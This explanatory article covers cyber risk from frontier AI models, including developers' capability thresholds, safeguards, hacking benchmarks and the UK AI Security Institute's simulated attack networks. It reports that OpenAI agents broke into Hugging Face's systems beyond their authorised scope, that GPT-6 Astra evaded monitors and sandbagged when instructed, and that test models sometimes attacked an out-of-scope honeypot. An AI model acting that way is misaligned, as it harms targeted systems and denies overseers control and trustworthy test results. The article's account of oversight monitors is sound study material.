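# Cyber risk from frontier AI models: capability testing, risk councils and restricted access

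## What cyber risk from AI models means, and how companies grade it

Cyber risk from AI models is the risk that a general-purpose AI system causes serious harm by breaking into computers or helping people do so. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because skill at writing and repairing software carries over to finding its weak points. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that requires stronger precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI grades its models against two formal cyber thresholds, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

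### One flaw, from discovery to attack or repair

In an invented example, a small company sells a file-transfer server that a few hundred hospitals use to exchange scans. Each incoming file starts with a number that gives its length, and the server sets aside that much memory without checking that the number is correct. Anyone who sends a file longer than its stated length can overwrite the adjacent memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Until the company learns about it, it is also a zero-day, so called because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. No patch (corrected code that removes the flaw) exists yet.

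Someone can find the mistake by reading the code or by sending the server malformed files until it crashes. A crash alone does not give the finder control of the machine. That requires working out which bytes land where in memory, getting past the operating system's protections, and often combining this flaw with another. The resulting code or series of steps that reliably gives access is called an exploit. A remote exploit works over a network against a machine to which the attacker has no existing access.

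Up to this point, attackers and defenders do the same work. A security researcher also has to find the flaw, and often writes an exploit to show the company how serious the problem is and to let it check later that the patch works. The researcher then reports the flaw privately, the company writes a patch, and the hospitals install it. An attacker instead tells nobody, runs the exploit against a hospital that never agreed to a test, and moves from that server into the rest of the network to copy patient records or lock them for ransom. The patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed, and build an exploit for hospitals that have not updated yet.

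Vulnerability research is therefore dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and that no system could fully prevent misuse without severely hurting defensive work. Whether a request to turn a crash into an exploit is legitimate depends on who is asking, whose machine the exploit will run on and whether the owner has agreed, but very little of this shows in the text of the request.

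So a developer has to assess uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A skilled attacker might save a few weeks of work breaking into the hospital server. A beginner might carry out an attack they couldn't have managed before, and a criminal gang might attack fifty such products at once. The company's own engineers get uplift too, and if they use the model first, they can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

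### Misuse, theft, and a model acting outside its instructions

Harm can come about by three routes, and a safeguard that blocks one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most familiar risk is misuse by a customer, who signs up for the service and uses the model to carry out attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for grading its models, sets out three claims a developer can try to establish in response. The first is that the model will not help, even when users try jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second is that monitors will catch the people it does help before the damage grows too large. The third is that the people with access will not abuse it. A developer can rely on any of these claims or a combination, as long as every plausible path to severe harm is covered.

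Theft of the model defeats nearly all of that. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on other machines with no filter around it and no account to ban. The thief can also retrain it to stop refusing. Protecting the weights takes ordinary security work. For its stronger models, OpenAI requires strict limits on who can reach the weights, multi-factor authentication, separated networks, round-the-clock incident staff and outside audits. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company added encryption and further weight protections for Astra, which was then unreleased.

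The remaining route is that a model working on a legitimate task can go beyond what anyone authorised and break into something. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Identity checks don't prevent this, because it requires neither a malicious customer nor a thief. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) points out that unauthorised action by a model is a risk during internal development as well as after release, so the danger starts before customers can misuse the model.

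The safeguards against it are training that keeps the model within its authorised scope, sandboxes (sealed environments with little or no network access) and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

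When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The testers had told the model to hide, so the result shows that it can sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to, but is weaker evidence that it tends to do so on its own.

Hacking ability makes this route worse in a way that knowledge of biology, for example, does not, because sandboxes and monitors are software and can be hacked. OpenAI noted in 2025 that a model able to bypass them and pursue long tasks on its own could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

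### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer sets it in advance so that the rule is fixed before a finished product and a launch date create pressure to weaken it.

OpenAI ties its thresholds to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital falls far below that level. The company has other rules and safeguards for lesser harms.

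Whether a model reaches a threshold depends on what it can do without its safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A model may therefore reach a threshold even if ordinary customers can't use its dangerous skills. OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough, and covers this in a separate report. The company sets scores in advance that indicate a model may be near a threshold, but bases the final decision on all the evidence. It treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

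Because of that uncertainty, OpenAI has more than once acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach its lower cyber threshold. In August 2026 it tightened its controls on Astra once it could not rule out that Astra had reached the upper one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines the lower threshold, High, as the point where a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. For example, the model might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with extra security), or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In December 2025, OpenAI said more concretely that a High model can either develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or give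 meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

The April and December wordings do not quite match. A model that automatically found and exploited flaws, but only in poorly defended systems, might meet the April text but not the December one. A model that gave a human intruder good advice throughout a stealthy break-in would meet the December text but might not meet the April one, which depends on automation. The difference matters mainly for models close to the threshold.

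The upper threshold, Critical, also has two alternative conditions:

- Given suitable tools but working without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and build working zero-day exploits for them.
- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

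Critical is easier to reach than it may look because its two conditions are joined by "or". OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that either condition is enough. A model that could find the flaw in the hospitals' file server, and similar flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, would be Critical even if it was hopeless at planning an intrusion. So would a model that found no zero-days but, told only to get the patient records out of a well-guarded network, worked out a new way to do it and succeeded. Both models would have stayed at High if OpenAI had required both conditions.

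The phrase "without human intervention" distinguishes a model that replaces an expert from one that assists an expert. If a person still has to choose which code to examine, discard the false leads and repair the half-working exploit, the small number of people who can do this limits the number of exploits. Once the model does all of this, the limit is computing power, which anyone with money can buy. Somebody still gives the model its goal and starts it. OpenAI's plain-language restatement of the condition, "without a person guiding each step", is a little looser than the original. In the condition about whole attacks, the words "given only a high level desired goal" make the same distinction.

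Other words in the definition are less exact. OpenAI gives no number for "many", and the definition doesn't specify which systems count as critical or how well defended a hardened one must be. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same test results meet the definition.

The two levels also require safeguards at different stages. For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company, and strong security around the weights. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's reasoning is that High models make existing kinds of attack more frequent, while Critical models make possible a kind with no ready precedent.

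In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would look like. Its framework required a halt to further development until it had, and the company expected to update the text before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra possibly at the Critical threshold, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the Critical label in November, to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

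OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Competition shapes Anthropic's policy much more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems with wide access in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research and development.

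Hacking still plays a minor role. For several of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that theft of the model's weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. For the more dangerous models, this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover the four listed dangers and can cover others. It could hold back a model because of its hacking skill, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but the threshold table does not require it to.

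One plausible reason for the gap is the policy's high bar for catastrophic risk, which Anthropic takes to mean things like existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Most hacking falls far short of that, although a long failure of power grids or payment systems might qualify. The company also doubts that anyone can yet write precise tests and safeguards far in advance. It no longer promises to meet its full recommendations alone, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI develops. That argument has some force, but without a cyber threshold, outsiders cannot tell beforehand how good at hacking a Claude model would have to be before Anthropic restricted it, and afterwards they have no stated limit against which to judge the company.

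The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets formal thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. This is a test of uplift, so an assessor has to estimate what attackers would do with the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what the model can do by itself, which is easier to demonstrate in a laboratory but is a weaker guide to how much damage would follow.

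### The layers of safeguard

Developers use much the same protections whatever their policy. They train the model to refuse requests that would clearly help an attack. Because some people get past refusals, they add system-level filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them or, as OpenAI describes, pass them to a less capable model. They also monitor accounts across conversations to catch users who split a request for an exploit into harmless-looking pieces, and they can ban those users. Identity checks let developers relax these restrictions for a hospital's security team while keeping them for strangers. Finally, a company can withhold the model, or its strongest version, from everyone except a few testers. All of these measures can hinder honest users, and OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate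 defensive work. Withholding the model is the surest protection against malicious customers, but it means the maker of that file-transfer server has to find its flaw without the model's help. It also doesn't protect against a stolen copy or a model that misbehaves in the laboratory.

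## How developers test a model's hacking ability

To decide which of those safeguards a model needs, a developer first has to find out how well the model can hack without them. Most tests involve an agent, which is the model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The testers put the agent in a sealed environment with a target and count how often it breaks in. Since 2025, models have reached the top score on one test after another, so developers have had to keep moving to harder ones.

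### Capture-the-flag challenges

The earliest tests were multiple-choice questions about security, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Testers then borrowed capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from hacking competitions. The organisers of a challenge prepare a target with a weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, inside it. Anyone who hands in the flag must have broken in, so marking is automatic. OpenAI gives its models a Linux machine with common attack tools, and its challenges range from exploiting a web application to breaking an encryption scheme. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

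It is hard to say how much more dangerous that made the models. The designer of a CTF challenge makes sure there is a way in, and the program is usually small. The hospitals' file server from the earlier example might have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and it may not contain a flaw that an attacker can use.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High as a precaution, continuing the approach it had taken since December. It has since given the same rating to GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Thinking and the GPT-5.6 family. Solving puzzles doesn't prove that a model has the practical attacking ability that High describes, but a low score doesn't rule it out either, because better prompts or longer runs can bring out ability that the testers missed. Rating a model too low is also a more serious mistake than rating it too high, since OpenAI may then release a powerful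 attack tool with too little protection, whereas a mistaken High rating puts some honest users through unnecessary checks.

OpenAI soon had to replace the original challenges because models could solve most of them, according to its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model). GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved the 63 new challenges, even with a lot of computing power, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, scored 96.7%. Part of that gain comes from selection, since OpenAI had picked the challenges because the older model failed them. Even so, the new set was nearly too easy to be useful within a few model releases.

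Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges, has also become too easy for the best models. Most models scored below 25% on it through late 2024, but the best score had risen to 82% by November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In 2026, Anthropic judged Cybench no longer informative for Claude Mythos Preview. Once a model solves nearly every challenge, even a much more capable model can score only slightly higher. Developers can still use Cybench to check that a model is weak at hacking.

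OpenAI's other test for the High threshold is CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI withheld the source code and the description of the flaw, so the model had to probe each application from the outside. The company's experts consider these flaws fairly easy. OpenAI is interested in how consistently the model finds them, because an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt spends less and is harder to detect than one who tries hundreds of times.

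### Reproducing and exploiting known flaws

CyberGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, moved testing to real software on a large scale, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent gets the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that the main measure of success is a crash. For the hospitals' server, the agent would only have to produce the file with the wrong length. The leading models are also getting close to the maximum score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The 1.8-point gap between the top two is weak evidence of which would be more useful to an attacker, especially when the test stops at the crash.

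*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, but not the patch. It has to turn these into code execution, which means making the target run commands the agent chooses. It proves it has succeeded by reading a flag that ordinary users of the target machine can't read. Academics at Berkeley, two other American universities and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy designed the test. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are co-authors, and the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

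One of the successes shows how much work it takes to turn a crash into an exploit. GPT-5.4 started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The agent worked out why the error occurred and found a variant of the code that read memory it shouldn't have had access to. The agent extended this until it could read any memory in the process, then used what it found to make V8 run the program that prints the flag. The flaw became public only after the model's training data ended.

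Given two hours and one attempt per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.4 managed 54, and no other model more than 15. The targets had some standard defences switched off, such as the one that shuffles memory addresses so that an attacker can't predict them. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the V8 attack. The first results therefore overstate what these models could have done to well-configured machines, although 45 working exploits against defended targets is still a lot.

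The scoring rule, by contrast, lowers the scores. A second AI agent reads the record of each attempt and rejects it if the first agent broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags. The rule makes sense for a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The total number of flags captured is arguably a better guide to the danger from attackers, who can use any flaw that gets them in.

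Scores have risen since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, gives OpenAI's results as 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, from Help Net Security, gives OpenAI's results as 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and Astra respectively with extra security training. If the four figures are comparable, that training added about 2 points to Sol's score and 6 to Astra's, while the step from Sol to Astra added 12. Progress in general-purpose models therefore seems to have mattered more on this test than extra security training.

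Comparing these figures with older ones is risky. Neowin reported an ExploitGym score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than its successor's 32.1%. Yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows the successor scoring higher. The results probably differ because OpenAI had by then rebuilt the test in a new, more tightly isolated environment, and the rebuilt version was harder.

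Lee and Brumley, both of Carnegie Mellon University and the latter also of the security company Bugcrowd, object to pass-or-fail scoring. Their ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the source code and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. All of V8's normal defences stay on, including the heap sandbox, which confines a corrupted JavaScript object to a limited region of memory. ExploitBench measures progress in 16 steps, which run from reaching the faulty code, through crashing V8 and controlling memory inside the sandbox, to escaping the sandbox and running the attacker's own code. Automatic checks confirm each step. For example, to test whether an agent can read arbitrary memory, the checker hides a random number in memory and compares it with the agent's answer.

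Scoring models by step shows differences that a single pass mark would miss. None of the eight publicly available models in the original tests achieved code execution in the standard setting. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the sandbox on 12, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered only 5 and never got further. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved full code execution on 18. Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

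RemoteExploitBench tests models on business server software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab, the database PostgreSQL and the automation tool Jenkins. This makes it closer to the remote exploits in OpenAI's December 2025 description of High. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, so this test may not stay useful for long either. In a separate test without access to source code, the same model found 40.3% of the known vulnerabilities. Finding flaws without the source code still seems harder for it than attacking benchmark software that can be broken into.

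### Searching for unknown flaws

In the most open-ended tests, nobody tells the agent where the flaw is or whether there is one. OpenAI gives a model the current release of an open-source project and asks for the most damaging exploit it can build and a written report. It then grades how serious the findings are and whether the model rated their severity correctly. Inflated ratings matter because the software's maintainers have to check every report. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than Sol on this test.

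The specialised model did worse, however, on a similar test. The agent again gets an open-ended request to search a project, but this one has at least one known vulnerability. The agent earns points for finding severe flaws, known or new, proving that they work and writing a good report. OpenAI attributes the specialised model's lower score to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Missing detail is a problem for defenders, who need enough information to write a patch, but it would matter little to an attacker.

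VulnLMP is OpenAI's most demanding internal test of this kind. The model works on widely used software over long periods and can pursue many lines of investigation at once. It has to choose which parts of the program to examine, build its own tools and discard misleading crashes before it tries to write an exploit. VulnLMP therefore comes closer than any CTF challenge to testing whether a model can work "without human intervention", which is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

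Searching real programs for flaws can turn up zero-days. GPT-5.6 Cyber found two in V8 that together allowed an escape from the heap sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. But the results of such searches are hard to compare. There is no full list of the flaws in a real program, so nobody can say what share the model found, and each round of fixes makes the next search harder.

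### Why the same model can get different scores

Despite its special training in exploit development, GPT-5.6 Cyber also scored lower than Sol on ExploitBench. The standard version of the test allows 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action, such as running a command. Within that limit, Sol performed best and used fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, so part of Sol's lead came from working faster. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to reason at greater length, and a fixed limit puts a slower, more thorough method at a disadvantage.

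Every limit favours some models over others. Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a cost limit would penalise expensive models, and a time limit would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. ExploitGym's two-hour limit had allowed some models about eight times as many turns as others. A turn limit avoids this, but it counts a turn that runs one small command the same as a turn that runs a long program.

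For judging risk, it matters more whether a model would keep making progress if the limit were higher. Wang and colleagues gave two Claude models six hours per flaw instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when time ran out, so its score depended on when the testers stopped. Real attackers can continue for as long as they are willing to pay. In the ExploitBench tests, an average attempt cost about $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5.

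Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, has a similar effect. OpenAI runs capability tests at the maximum setting to get an upper bound, but tests everyday safety at the lowest because most people use the models that way. The upper bound applies only to the setup OpenAI tried, because further training or better tools could bring out more ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Repeated attempts also raise scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts.

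The way a developer prompts a model also affects its test results. Lee and Brumley prompted agents during their runs, for example to submit what they had so far or to continue after stopping early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8's sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because many of its runs ended in technical failures. A developer that tests only one style of prompting can therefore underestimate a model.

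Refusals lower a model's score even when it has the skill to do the task. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through programmes for approved researchers, with the companies' filters off, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had done anything, and the remaining attempts made no progress. That result reflects how well the filters worked and doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be if someone got round them.

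Testers can correct for refusals in several ways. In its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as correct, which raised Astra's result on one set of questions from 63% to 90%. This gives a cautious upper limit, but in exploit tests it would credit a model with attacks that nobody has seen it carry out. Testers can instead use a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Cyber with Astra on tasks that Astra did not refuse. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber still did better on most of them, so its lead was not due only to fewer refusals.

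Contamination raises scores, because a model that read about a flaw, its patch or a finished exploit during training may remember the answer rather than work it out. noze lists ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol, but on a version with flaws from June to August 2026 the scores were 39.0% and 11.5%. Familiarity with the older flaws probably explains part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the figures don't separate the two explanations. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 27.5 percentage points, however, so contamination can't account for the whole difference between the models.

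A model may also realise that it is being tested. The system card for Astra calls reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". OpenAI measures this only where the model writes it down. In a test of ability, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which a model can do even if the checker is sound enough to stop it from faking a working exploit. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra held back in its ordinary tests.

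A model's awareness that it is being tested matters more in tests of behaviour, where the model should leave something alone. In OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot, the agent can reach a vulnerable service outside its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Cyber kept away from the service in 94.49% of tests, so it attacked in about one test in 18. GPT-6 Cyber kept away in 99.93%. Neither model had the safety instructions that accompany the released model. The improvement is large, but a model that had learned to recognise the trap would score the same as one that respected its limits everywhere.

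### From a score to a threshold judgement

OpenAI uses some benchmark scores as evidence for a High or Critical rating, but they don't directly determine it. Its system card for GPT-5.6 lists CTF challenges and CVE-Bench as evidence for High, VulnLMP as evidence for Critical, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench as informational only. Sol met OpenAI's threshold for High on the CTF challenges. In a long search of widely used, hardened software, it produced no working exploit of critical severity in standard configurations, and OpenAI concluded that it was below Critical. GPT-5.6 Cyber got the same rating despite its V8 findings, which is consistent with the Critical definition's requirement of "many" hardened systems.

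A developer needs a threat model to decide which tests should count. A threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it and what currently stops them. OpenAI works on threat models with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by leading AI companies. OpenAI says the aim is to identify the main bottlenecks for different attackers and how a model might remove them. A small criminal gang may be unable to write an exploit for the hospitals' server, while a government agency may already have one and worry mainly about getting caught. The same gain on ExploitGym would therefore help the gang a great deal but make very little difference to the agency.

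Specialists then look at what the model did, including work that no benchmark scored. In August 2026, OpenAI relied on both test results and expert assessments when it decided that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. An expert can tell whether an exploit would work outside the laboratory, or whether a failed attempt needed only a small correction to succeed. But outsiders find these judgements harder to check than a score, particularly when the details have to stay secret until someone fixes the flaws. Tests on simulated networks, which the UK AI Security Institute uses, add evidence about whole attacks that tests of single flaws can't provide.

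OpenAI also brings in outside testers. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives the agent a security goal on real devices, databases and online services, with no planted flaw and no suggested route. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that these systems keep the protections that make them hard to attack in practice. The company also runs CyScenarioBench, in which the agent has to carry out an attack with many stages, and a set of smaller exercises called Atomic Challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for OpenAI's two general-purpose models:

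| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular predicts how difficult each challenge will be, but its levels don't match the results, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Only seven challenges are rated Elite, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so a score of zero at that level is weak evidence of a firm limit. The set of challenges also changes. Sol solved 19 of 197 in Irregular's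 first report on it, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Astra was much better than Sol at finding flaws and completing long attacks, but hardly better at avoiding detection. An attacker held back mainly by good monitoring would therefore have gained less from Astra than one would expect from the overall totals.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one example, Astra found and exploited an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would normally also have to escape. Socket reports that OpenAI's own experts saw Astra build a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's finding, because the tests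 were different and one defended component is easier to beat than a system with every protection in place.

Irregular later tested GPT-6 Cyber and found that it was broadly comparable to Astra and that neither could get past fully hardened targets. OpenAI's benchmarks had shown a clearer lead for GPT-6 Cyber. ExploitGym provides the flaw and measures only whether a model can exploit it, which is work that GPT-6 Cyber's extra training covered. An attacker who is given only a well-defended target also has to find the flaw and get through every remaining layer of protection, so a six-point lead on ExploitGym is poor evidence that GPT-6 Cyber would do better than Astra against such a target.

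## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A criminal who breaks into the hospitals' file server controls one machine but usually wants something stored on another. To reach the patient records, the intruder has to find out what else is on the network, steal a password that works there, log in to another machine and repeat this until one machine gives access to the records. A test of a single flaw doesn't cover these steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests them on whole attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising and measuring attacks.

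Experts build AISI's ranges so that completing each stage of an attack makes the next one possible. The agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it without human help. SpecterOps (2026), a security firm that helped AISI design its ranges, says that they require long-term reasoning and movement between machines and are much larger than traditional CTF challenges. The firm has an interest in the comparison because it sells such ranges, but simple arithmetic shows why a long chain of stages is a different kind of test.

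Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If each step works 98% of the time, the chance rises to 52%. A model that looks nearly perfect on isolated tasks can therefore fail most long attacks, and a small gain in reliability can greatly increase how many it completes. Real agents can retry a failed step or look for another route, so this calculation underestimates their chances. But to recover, an agent has to notice the failure and keep track of what it learned hours earlier.

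### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to copy sensitive data out of an internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and use them to move between machines. At one stage it has to work out how a program functions without its source code. It works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux with built-in attack tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

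According to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a secondary summary, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven models in AISI's first published tests, completing about 16 of the 32 steps on average at a cost of around £65 per attempt. It's hard to say how dangerous that made the model, because an intruder who gets stuck halfway has not reached the database but may already control several machines and could do damage from there.

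In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other range at the time, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. CyberScoop describes the networks in these ranges as small and undefended.

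OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. gentic.news gives AISI's result as 2 successes in 10 attempts, while the report on the newer Mythos checkpoint gives 3 in 10, and neither explains the difference. AISI may have repeated or rescored an attempt between its first post on GPT-5.5 and its May update, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence about the model's ability.

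### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%, just as a fair coin can land heads only three times in ten. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small samples, gives an interval of roughly 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and roughly 31% to 83% for 6 in 10.

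The two intervals overlap a lot, so the results for The Last Ones are only modest evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5 had 2 successes and the first Mythos checkpoint had 3, which is much too small a difference to rank them.

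An attacker may need only one success, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. If the true success rate is 30%, the probability that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one success. With a true rate of 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 44%. With a rate of 60%, the top, it is 99%. A model that often fails can therefore still pose a serious risk to any network that an attacker can try repeatedly.

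The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. On a real network it might, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who then change passwords or disconnect a machine. And if the model lacks a skill it needs to get past a particular server, a fifth attempt may be no more likely to succeed than the first. The 83% is therefore closer to what an attacker could expect against a network that nobody watches, or against five similar companies, than against one well-run company.

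### Zero Energy

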